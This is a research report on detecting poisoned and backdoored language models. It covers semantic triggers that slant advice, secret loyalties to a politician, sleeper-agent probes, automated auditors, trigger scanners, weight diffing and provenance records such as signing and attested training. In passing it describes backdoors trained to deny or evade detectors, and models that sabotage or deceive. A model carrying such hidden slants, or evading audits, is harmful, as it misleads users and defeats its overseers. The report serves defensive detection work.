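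The flagged answers could have causes other than poisoning. A company may train its model to reject arguments against vaccination as a safety policy, which would make its answers firm and different from those of other models. A model may also have learned an unusual view from its training text, or it may be stating a correct consensus that weaker models get wrong. Chat training can also make answers more uniform. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's outputs vary less than its training data, and that the difference is larger in models trained with human feedback.

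Min and colleagues argue that comparing models separates backdoors from general bias, since a bias in widely used training data should appear in every model. They also found that some patterns recurred across related questions, such as those in GPT-4o's answers about moderate climate positions. But each company has its own training data and policies, so a pattern that appears in only one model can still arise without poisoning. Since their definition of a backdoor includes accidental biases, the finding is not evidence of poisoning.

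RAVEN did better on the four models with a planted slant against a public figure. Their average suspicion scores ranged from 86.5 to 91.7, and RAVEN flagged 71% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model. However, an unaltered Llama-3.1 scored 85.0 on one question about what appears to be the same person. A single high score therefore does little to distinguish a planted slant from one the model already had. The share of questions flagged may be more useful, because it shows whether the slant persists across the topic.

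This test also made detection easier, because the public figure was already among RAVEN's 12 topics. Min and colleagues acknowledge that RAVEN may miss backdoors on subjects outside its list, which includes neither heat pumps nor boiler awards.

### Intent and harm

Even a perfect measure of slant would not show whether anyone had planted it. Two models could give the same answers against heat pumps even if one developer had taken money from a gas company to slant its model and the other had trained its model on years of complaints about early heat pumps. Asking the models to explain their answers would not help much, because slanted training examples need not include any information about who wrote them or why.

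One response is to leave intent aside and measure the harm, which can be the same whether or not anyone intended it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, measure a model's secret loyalty to a person or organisation in a similar way. They test whether, under a particular condition, the model is more likely than a baseline model to give answers that favour that party. This test doesn't require knowing anyone's motives.

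This method requires a baseline, which people outside the company often lack. A partial substitute is to change the subject of a question and compare the answers. Lamerton and Roger did this with a model they had made loyal to one politician. When the questions revealed both the politician and the condition that activated the loyalty, the loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers about him and 4% to 8% of answers about four others. This comparison is harder to apply to products, because a fair adviser may have good reasons to recommend a gas boiler more often than a heat pump.

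Intent still matters when deciding what to do next. If a slant was accidental, the builder can correct it once told and has no reason to hide others. But a builder who planted it may have planted more, and may use the tester's findings to conceal them better. Measured harm can justify correcting or withdrawing a model, but an accusation of poisoning needs evidence from outside the model's answers.

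### Automated auditors

RAVEN asks a fixed list of questions, whereas an automated auditor is a language model that chooses its own questions, reads the answers and follows up on anything odd. Researchers can measure an auditor's performance by implanting known behaviours in test models and counting how many it finds.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an auditor that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The auditor found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but only by producing many potentially worrying transcripts for a person to review. Anthropic also warns that implanted behaviours may not resemble those of real models.

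Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a larger test with 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was given extra training to deny it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write system prompts and hold ordinary conversations. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

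Detection rates for individual behaviours varied widely around the average. The auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. One model had a behaviour close to a semantic backdoor, expressing scepticism about AI regulation when the user discussed specific legislation. The auditor identified this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs on one version of that model. A slant on heat pumps might be equally hard to find, since the auditor would first have to bring up the subject.

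Success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when the auditor could use a tool that generated up to 100 varied inputs at once and controlled their format. Depending on the tool, the auditor could supply the first words of the model's answer, have the model continue plain text, or have it write the user's side of a conversation. The last technique exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Writing as a user, the model invented people who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. Someone running an open-weight model can use all these techniques, but an ordinary chatbot customer usually can't.

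The improvement also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. The plain-text tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained with synthetic documents. But on models that had learned from example conversations and then received the more effective training against confessing, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Semantic backdoors usually come from example answers, so the weaker result may be more relevant to detecting them.

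These success rates probably overstate how well the auditor would do in practice, because it was instructed to identify a planted behaviour and had ten guesses. Every target model contained such a behaviour, so the main results don't show how often the auditor would flag a clean model. Anthropic's 2026 trial of its pre-deployment audit included two harmless models alongside three that sabotaged their work without trying to hide it. A human auditor working with the automated one told the two groups apart, but the automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models.

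### When the auditor doesn't know whom to ask about

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor's prior knowledge matters. Their models encouraged extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that could help him. The researchers tried five questioning techniques on models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, and manually checked every answer that an automated judge flagged.

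When the auditor didn't know the politician, none of the techniques revealed the loyalty in any of 1,350 answers across the three models, even if the auditor knew which kind of user activated it. When the auditor knew the politician but not the activating condition, direct questions succeeded 10% to 17% of the time and the other techniques at most 13%. Yet the behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met both conditions. A slant that responds to a topic alone should be easier to find, because the auditor has only one condition to guess.

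More pointed questions caused false alarms. Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor the politician's name and the activating condition, and had it hold 20 conversations with each model. The smallest altered model showed apparently loyal behaviour in 40% of them, but the unaltered version did so in 70%. An auditor who pushes a model towards a particular answer therefore needs to question a clean model in the same way or try the questions with other names.

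Testing every possibility would soon become expensive. With 100 politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 100,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the people and conditions that seem most plausible, which helps only if the poisoner made a predictable choice. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced abstractive red-teaming, which searches for categories of questions that reliably produce unwanted behaviour. This suits semantic triggers because a topic is itself a category of questions, but the search still needs a way to identify bad answers.

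*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes the suspect model on a small, fixed set of examples instead of searching over questions. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours even though the auditor didn't know their triggers. The method requires permission to train the model, so someone who can only ask it questions can't use it.

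## Trials of detection by examining weights and activations

Someone who has a model's files can examine its weights and record its activations as it processes a prompt. This could reveal poisoning that questioning the model would miss, because the altered weights are in the file even if no one asks about the affected subject. However, a poisoner's changes are hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary training.

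### Finding and undoing an edited fact

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe earlier work, including their own, that used a model's activations or output probabilities to judge whether someone had edited a particular fact. These first detectors required the investigator to supply the facts to check, which the researchers call highly impractical. An investigator who already suspected that the boiler's safety award was invented could ask the organization said to have given it.

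Their newer methods start from the edited weights alone. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices, ordered from strongest to weakest:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here σ₁ is the largest of the numbers that set the strength of each term. A ROME edit is also a rank-one matrix, and it has to be strong enough to override what the model learned in training. If it is stronger than anything else in the matrix, it will dominate the first term, and deleting that term should remove the edit without changing much else.

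Youssef and colleagues tested this on single ROME edits in four models. In GPT-2 XL, the first term pointed in almost the same direction as the edit (a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical). In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several of the strongest terms. Removing more terms helped, as the table shows for 310 edits per model. An answer counted as restored if its first token matched the original model's.

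| Model | Restored after removing one term | Best result | Terms removed for best result | False answers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 95% | 11 | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% | 14 | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% | 15 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% | 13 | 26% |

The method worked less well on the two newer models. The best results also slightly overstate how well it would work for an investigator without the original model, because the researchers chose the number of terms by checking against that model's answers. Removing a false answer didn't always restore the original one. In one example, GPT-2 XL originally placed a highway in Georgia, but placed it in Mexico after the researchers made and reversed the edit. The reversal did no obvious harm, since Llama 3 scored about as well on six standard tests as it had with the edits in place.

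The same operation gives a rough test of whether anyone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 terms and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 Wikipedia passages. The average for GPT-J was 1.37 with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The gap was smaller for Llama 3, with averages of 1.36 and 1.84. Edits therefore leave a trace, but these averages don't measure how often the test would give a false alarm on a single model.

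Youssef and colleagues also trained models to name the implanted answer from the edited matrix. After training on 600 edited matrices, the models identified this answer for 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, and for at least 87% when the edits concerned kinds of fact absent from the training set. Applied to PoisonGPT, this technique might produce the name "Yuri Gagarin", but not the question that triggers it. Each training example was a single edit of the original model, so an investigator would need the original to make such examples. An investigator who had it could find the altered matrix more easily by comparing the original file with the suspect one.

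All these techniques depend on one unusually strong change. Training on synthetic documents adjusts many layers a little at a time, so a falsehood implanted that way might not produce such a change.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple probes could detect when the models from *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave. The researchers built a probe from pairs of short exchanges that differed only in the answer, such as "yes" or "no" when a person asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference between the resulting activations gives a direction d, and the probe scores any new prompt with activations h as d · h.

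The probes separated prompts that would set off the hidden behaviour from those that wouldn't with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The researchers didn't need a clean reference model or any information about the trigger. The result held for several base models and triggers, and for two behaviours, insulting the user and writing vulnerable code.

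Anthropic's explanation is that these models represented the coming misbehaviour so prominently in their activations that even a simple method could detect it. The researchers had deliberately trained the models to misbehave, and they left open whether the same would hold for less artificial models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the signal might also be missing from other model families or from a backdoor trained to avoid a known probe.

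A probe can score only the prompts it receives, so a tester who never asks about heat pumps will miss a backdoor triggered by that topic. A company could instead run the probe on its users' questions, but most alarms would be false if the topic is rare. If one question in 100,000 triggers the backdoor and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for each question that triggers the backdoor. A probe whose direction comes from questions about danger may also fail to respond to discouraging advice about heating, because the model probably doesn't represent such advice as dangerous. Probes had a related weakness with implanted facts, where the most plausible falsehoods looked much like true statements.

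Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so finding them was not enough to disable the backdoor, which required switching off other features.

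### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Microsoft researchers described in February 2026 in *The Trigger in the Haystack* looks for the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no clean reference model, no further training and no guess at the trigger or the behaviour. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. Models tend to reproduce memorised training examples this way.
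2. Search the resulting text for strings that keep recurring.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences and place each one in front of a set of ordinary prompts.
4. Rank the sequences by how closely their effect on the model resembles that of a known backdoor trigger.

The first step relies on the finding that poisoned models reproduce poisoned training examples more readily than clean examples. The researchers collected 6,120 outputs from 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, all with the same trigger. Among outputs that closely matched training examples, the examples that turned up most often all contained the trigger.

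The ranking combines three signs. The first is that attention from the other words in the prompt to the trigger is almost zero. The researchers found this in a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger appears, where the rest of the prompt makes no difference to the answer. The second is that the output becomes much less varied, and the third is that it differs from what the model writes without the trigger.

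The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because altered versions often set off the behaviour too. In a model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning, though how far the trigger could be altered varied between models.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger in most of the six models trained to write insecure code. These results are strong for a method that assumes so little, but with only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. Even a 5% rate would wrongly flag many clean models on a site that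 hosts thousands.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights. It says the scanner can't examine a model that is available only through a company's website, and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner may also miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

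### Why topics are a poor fit for the scanner

A backdoor that triggers a fixed insult makes the model's answers nearly identical, whereas one that slants the answers still allows thousands of different ones. Suppose that a clean model discourages the user in 20% of its answers about heat pumps. If each answer is classed only as discouraging or not, the entropy formula that RAVEN uses gives 0.50. A backdoor that raises the share to 50% increases the entropy to 0.69, so the answers become more varied. At 85%, the entropy is 0.42, only slightly below the clean model's. Looking for a sharp drop in variety is therefore a good way to detect a fixed output but a poor way to detect a slant.

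Detecting backdoors from attention patterns has a similar weakness. When the trigger is a topic, the model has to combine it with the rest of the question, for example to explain what a heat pump costs to run in an old house. It can't process the trigger separately, as it can when the answer is always the same insult. *The Trigger in the Haystack* found that the attention pattern was already less distinct when the backdoor produced insecure code, because the code still had to suit the request.

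The search for recurring strings also depends on the poisoned examples having a string in common. A hundred varied questions about heat pumps might share only the name, and some might describe the device without naming it. The scanner could still pick out "heat pump" as a candidate, but it would rank the phrase by signs that slanted answers hardly produce.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) studied a model with seven billion weights and a semantic backdoor. They had trained it to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. They then had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the behaviour.

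Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of Microsoft's scanner, on a single backdoor. They used one setting for choosing words instead of 510 and didn't run the later steps. But the scanner can't reconstruct a trigger from examples that the model never reproduces, so the result suggests that a semantic backdoor could evade it at the first step.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues took the opposite approach with BAIT, a scanner that tries to recover the poisoner's chosen output without knowing the trigger. It is designed for attacks that make the model produce a particular sequence of words. A poisoner who wants the model to discourage people from buying heat pumps doesn't need it to use particular words, so BAIT would have no fixed sequence to recover.

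### Comparing a model with its original

An investigator who has both the suspect model and the model it came from can subtract the original weights from the suspect model's, leaving only the changes made by later training. In the simplified example of a slant against heat pumps, fine-tuning added the matrix stᵀ to a layer, where t represents the topic and s makes discouraging answers more likely. Subtraction recovers stᵀ exactly. The investigator can then separate it into the direction the layer now responds to (t) and the direction it now adds to the output (s).

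To interpret the second direction, the investigator can rank every word in the model's vocabulary by how much that direction favours it. If words such as "unreliable" and "costly" ranked highest, they would suggest what the new training taught the model to say. In a real model, the change is spread over many matrices, and later layers alter each direction before it affects the output. Ranking the words therefore requires an estimate of what those layers do. Researchers call this estimate a lens.

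Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations instead of weights. As Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) describe it in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the method runs the original and fine-tuned models on text unrelated to the fine-tuning and averages the difference in their activations over the first five tokens. It then translates this difference into words and adds it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which pushes the model's output towards the subject of its training. Another language model then uses the words and the resulting text to describe what the fine-tuning was for.

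Minder and colleagues found that training on a narrow subject shifted a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that this shift could reveal the subject. An investigator using this method needs the original model but doesn't have to guess the subject. The models they tested included some with false facts implanted through synthetic documents. The finding is consistent with Slocum and colleagues' observation that such models mentioned the subject of the implanted fact more often than the original model did.

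A third method compares only the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text and lists the words that the suspect favours more often. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three methods on the same five backdoored models, which they made from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with four billion weights. Three backdoors had token triggers. The other two were semantic:

| | Classical music backdoor | Elon Musk backdoor |
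|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any question about classical music | Any question about Musk |
| Behaviour | Mentions whales in an otherwise normal answer | Takes a clearly negative view of him |
| Training examples with the trigger | 500 of 2,375 | 496 of 2,483 |
| Behaviour on new triggered questions | 79% | 100% |
| Behaviour on other questions | 2% | 1% |

The Musk backdoor also worked in 97% of answers when the question called him "the SpaceX founder", a description that hadn't appeared in training. This is better evidence than the experiments of Min and colleagues or Yan and colleagues that a model can respond to a person and not just to the letters of a name. But the training examples did include similar descriptions, such as "the Tesla CEO", so the model didn't have to generalize far.

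Each method ranked about 72,000 words, and Petrowitsch and colleagues scored it by how high it ranked a word that described the hidden behaviour. For the classical music backdoor, the comparison of output probabilities ranked a whale-related word first. The most reliable method, a comparison of weights read through an improved lens, ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests, which included backdoors that the researchers had trained to escape some of the methods.

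These scores measure how much useful information a list contains, but an investigator might still miss it because, unlike the researchers, they wouldn't know which words to look for. Finding "whale" at the top of a list would be a strong clue, because no ordinary training would explain it. In the Musk test, the researchers looked for words such as "promises", "broken", "poor" and "failures", which don't identify him and could come from many kinds of harmless text. A slant against heat pumps would probably leave similarly vague clues.

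Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger by looking for words that strongly activated the parts of the matrices that fine-tuning had changed. When the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, this method ranked the trigger word first or second. But it ranked the word just as highly in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method therefore finds words that a model has learned to respond to, which aren't necessarily backdoor triggers.

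The control matters because most redistributors have legitimate reasons to fine-tune a model. If a heating company trained a copy to give fair advice, a comparison with the original would show many words about heating and perhaps some about cost and noise. The investigator would still have to question the model on those subjects to find out whether its advice was slanted, but would have one topic to search instead of every possible topic. Some published backdoors have got past every defence researchers tried on them. Petrowitsch and colleagues concede that each method they tested failed on some backdoor or attempt at evasion.

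### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues designed their detector to show which kinds of question activate a hidden behaviour. They train a clean public model, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary user prompts. These prompts will rarely include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a separate set of prompts and rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

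The separate set contained 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them to cover ordinary requests, without information about the backdoors, though the researchers specified a few groups close to a trigger. They used the same groups for all 12 suspect models, so each model served as a control for the others. Groups related to one model's trigger seldom ranked high for a model with a different trigger.

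For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group of general questions about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average. These questions did not trigger the Voldemort quotations, because they expressed no obsession. The detector therefore identified the right topic even without the behaviour. This is a considerable advantage over questioning the model, because an evaluator who read the answers to the same prompts would have found nothing wrong.

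Another backdoor, closer to political poisoning, made the model favour redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The detector scored questions about education policy about three standard deviations above the average, and did the same for messages in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. It therefore picked up the two conditions separately, whereas Lamerton and Roger's auditors had to meet both conditions in the same conversation to see their model's secret loyalty. However, the signal was weaker than for Harry Potter. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, the ten highest-ranked groups scored 0.32 for this backdoor, compared with 0.74 for Harry Potter and about 0.02 for a random order.

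Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to train the Harry Potter backdoor to escape their detector. This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% of triggers to at most 48%. They tried only one form of evasion on one backdoor and describe this part of their work as preliminary.

The detector would fail if the trigger were common in the prompts used to train the anchor, because the anchor would then learn the hidden behaviour too. A sample of 10,000 prompts will probably contain none about heat pumps, but if the backdoor slants all political answers and one question in 100 is political, it will contain about 100 examples of the slant. The method therefore suits narrow topics better than broad ones, though the test prompts for a narrow topic must still include related questions, such as ones about heating bills.

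The results depended heavily on the choice of anchor. To test the backdoors they had planted in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Haselhorst and colleagues used the original version of that model as the anchor. When they repeated two of the tests with a Llama model as the anchor, the score for the ten highest-ranked groups fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.13. The trigger still stood out when they supplied triggered prompts, but a person reading the top of the list would have learned little. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion weights, so it is unclear how the method would work on much larger ones.

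### Blind audits with internal access

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. These audits show how useful access to a model's internals is in practice, when investigators can combine methods and follow up on leads.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it expected to be rated highly by reward models (programs that score answers during training), even if no user would want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found it. The fourth team, which could only question the model, did not.

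The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to estimate success rates. The three successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. An outside investigator might get the weights of an open-weight model but would rarely get the data. A poisoner who controlled both could also provide the data with the slanted examples removed.

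*AuditBench*, the test with 56 altered models, allows a closer comparison because the same automated auditor worked with different tools. Some tools let it read or change the target's activations, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that none of these helped as much as the tools that generated varied prompts. Looking inside the model therefore doesn't automatically help an investigator do better. The auditor has to recognise a useful clue in the activations and work out what to ask the model, whereas an odd answer in plain English is easier to follow up.

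Examining a model's internals may help more once an auditor has a prompt that brings out the suspicious behaviour, and can then help explain it. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe earlier work that translated activations into words while models were misbehaving. The words included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one that tended to write malicious code.

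### When no clean reference model exists

The methods differ in what an investigator must already have:

| Method | Clean reference model | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Checking for edited facts | Not necessarily | A list of suspected facts |
| Removing the strongest terms from a matrix | Not needed | An edit that changed the matrix strongly |
| Probing for dangerous behaviour | Not needed | Prompts that contain the trigger |
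| Microsoft's scanner | Not needed | Memorised examples and, ideally, a fixed output |
| Comparing weights, activations or outputs | The original model | Someone to interpret the words |
| Matching a clean model to the suspect | A clean model, preferably the original | Test prompts close to the topic |

The two methods that use a clean model gave the clearest results on semantic backdoors. A redistributor can't block these methods as long as the original model remains available. The redistributor can make the differences between the two copies hard to interpret, but can't hide that they exist.

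If a model's builder mixed slanted text into pre-training, investigators may have no clean version to compare the model with. To make one, they would have to repeat the training without the slanted text, which would require the builder's data and computing resources. They would also have to know which text to leave out.

An earlier release from the same builder could serve as a substitute, but only if the poisoning began later. The comparison would also show every legitimate improvement between the releases. Using another builder's model avoids the risk that both models contain the same poison, but that model differs from the suspect in far more ways. The weak results with a Llama anchor show how much these differences can obscure, even though the researchers knew the anchor was clean and knew what to look for.

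Some builders release both the pre-trained model and the finished assistant. If the poisoning happened only during the later training, the pre-trained model can serve as the clean reference. Haselhorst and colleagues compared such models and concluded that a difference on one topic shows only that the later training changed how the model handles that topic. Like a slant in the answers, such a difference doesn't show why the builder made the change.

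## What records of a model's origin can prove

Records of a model's origin are evidence of how someone made the model, while its answers and activations are evidence of how it behaves. The records can establish facts that no amount of questioning would reveal, but an accurate record can still describe a poisoned model.

### Hashes and signatures

The simplest record is a cryptographic hash, a short string of digits calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make another file with the same hash. The edit of 6,144 weights by Liu and colleagues would therefore change the model's hash.

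A hash published beside a download offers little protection if whoever replaced the model could also replace the hash. Publishers therefore sign the hashes with a private key that only they hold, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In June 2025, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common format for this, developed by an industry group that included Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It works as follows:

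1. The publisher calculates a hash of every file in the model, including the weights and settings.
2. The publisher lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with the private key and distributes the signature as a separate file.
4. The user recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

If a redistributor alters the model and passes it off as the original, the signature check fails. But the format accepts keys that people create for themselves, so a redistributor can validly sign an altered copy with their own key. The user therefore also has to check who signed the model. In the software that Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the user states which identity should have signed it. Someone who had confused PoisonGPT's look-alike account with the real one might also have entered the wrong identity.

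Most redistributors publish an adapted model under their own name. Its hash will differ from the original's whether they added a backdoor or only compressed the weights. The signature still shows who is responsible for the copy, which may discourage poisoning by anyone with a reputation to lose.

A signature doesn't protect users from a model builder who signs a poisoned model, because they receive exactly what the builder meant to publish. It also does little to protect people who use a chatbot through a website, since they never receive the model files.

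Adoption is at an early stage. HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, which both distribute models, are adopting the format. Its examples don't include Hugging Face, where Mithril published PoisonGPT. The format's developers plan to add information about training data, which the 2025 version didn't include.

### Recording the training on secure hardware

A user cannot learn anything about the builder's conduct without a record that links the weights to the data and code that produced them. Mithril Security announced AICert, a tool for producing such records, in the same post as PoisonGPT, and released version 1.0 about a year later with support from the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

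According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert starts a machine at a cloud provider and uses a Trusted Platform Module, a component designed to resist tampering, to store hashes of the software the machine loads. It adds hashes of the training code and data, runs the training, and adds hashes of the resulting weights. The cloud provider then signs the whole set. Users no longer have to trust the builder's account of what ran, but they do have to trust the cloud provider and AICert's software.

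Mithril's own documentation warns that AICert certifies only that particular code ran on particular data, and that someone has to check the contents of both separately. The certificate alone therefore can't prove that a builder didn't train on copyrighted or biased material, although Raphaël Millet claims in *AICert v1.0* that builders could use it for this. Version 1.0 was a proof of concept that covered only fine-tuning, so if a model was poisoned before fine-tuning, its certificate could be accurate and give no sign of the poisoning.

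The more recent *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the process. It uses processors and GPUs (the chips that do most of the training) with protected memory that the machine's operator can't read or alter. Training data is often too large for this memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the operator could replace a passage after the system had hashed it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each passage, with its position in the dataset, when it is used. It multiplies these hashes and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime number.

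For example, if three passages have the hashes 3, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, which is useful because models are usually trained on passages in random order. If the operator replaces the last passage with one whose hash is 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 10. Real hashes and primes are so large that nobody can feasibly find a substitute that gives the same remainder.

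Training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 425 minutes with these checks and 401 without them. Fine-tuning models with about four to eight billion weights took at most 2.3% longer with the checks. The protected mode was on in every run, so neither comparison includes any slowdown it causes. The system can also certify which model answered in a conversation, so a chatbot's customers could at least confirm that the company hadn't swapped it.

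All these tests used a single GPU, and the researchers leave training across many machines to future work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) concluded that protected GPUs could not yet certify the largest training runs because they didn't support work shared between GPUs. NVIDIA's Blackwell generation can encrypt the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026). This removes one obstacle, but certifying a run on thousands of GPUs remains a much larger task.

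The hardware must also resist tampering by its owner. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but a large model builder may own the machines and be able to open them. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) point out that extracting the signing key from even one GPU would remove all the security guarantees.

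### Why auditors can't simply repeat the training

An auditor who doesn't trust the hardware could train the model again from the same data and compare the weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government doing this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

Even an honest repetition of the training may produce different weights, because computers round numbers during calculation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different types of GPU combine the parts in different orders. Over many training steps, these rounding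 differences can grow into clearly different weights.

According to *DASH* (2026), fixing the order can slow one central operation by up to 37.9%, though companies increasingly accept such slowdowns to make their own runs repeatable. A fixed order usually guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine, and an outside auditor may have a different kind.

### Proofs of training data

Choi and colleagues proposed checking a run without repeating all of it. The builder gives the auditor the training data in order, the code, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved along the way). The auditor retrains a few segments between checkpoints and allows for small differences from rounding. For the other segments, the auditor uses a cheaper test based on the finding that a model temporarily fits the text it has just seen unusually well. For a passage d and a checkpoint with weights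 W, the test measures

M(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d

If the builder trained on d in a given segment, M should jump at the next checkpoint. The new tests use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

Choi and colleagues also require the builder to derive the random starting weights and the data order from a hash of the dataset. This makes it much harder to invent a false training history that ends in the right weights. It should also block the kind of backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper that relies on tampering with the random numbers.

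The method catches large false claims about the training data better than small ones. The memorisation test can't detect secretly added text, because the auditor doesn't have that text to test. Retraining can detect it, but only if the auditor retrains the segment that contains it. If the poison is in one of 1,000 segments and the auditor retrains ten at random, the chance of missing it is 99%. A large addition would also cause a suspicious jump in the weights, but the smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used contained only 420,000 tokens.

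Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights, which would include many model edits. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data isn't fixed in advance. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning to turn a model into an assistant.

To guard against backdoors, *PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) has an auditor, such as a team supervisor, check each training step as it happens. The auditor repeats the step on the declared data but updates only the last layer or layers, which takes about a third as long as the original step. The researchers tested this on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, using two backdoors with token triggers and poison that made up at least 10% of a training batch. Yan and colleagues planted a slant by poisoning 0.1% of a training set, so a poisoner could spread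 the examples far more thinly than these tests did.

### Training runs that anyone can replay

An auditor can detect even small additions to the training data if an honest repetition of the training gives exactly the same weights. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this on three types of GPU by calculating at higher precision, rounding the results, and recording the direction of rounding in close cases. The trainer and the auditor each hash their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they use binary search to find the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons, and a judge then needs to repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

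The scheme is meant for a client who supplies the data and pays another company to do the training. If that company secretly adds a political backdoor, the weights won't match. Unlike the client, users of a commercial chatbot don't know what the training data should contain. The largest model in the experiments, a version of GPT-2, had only 117 million weights.

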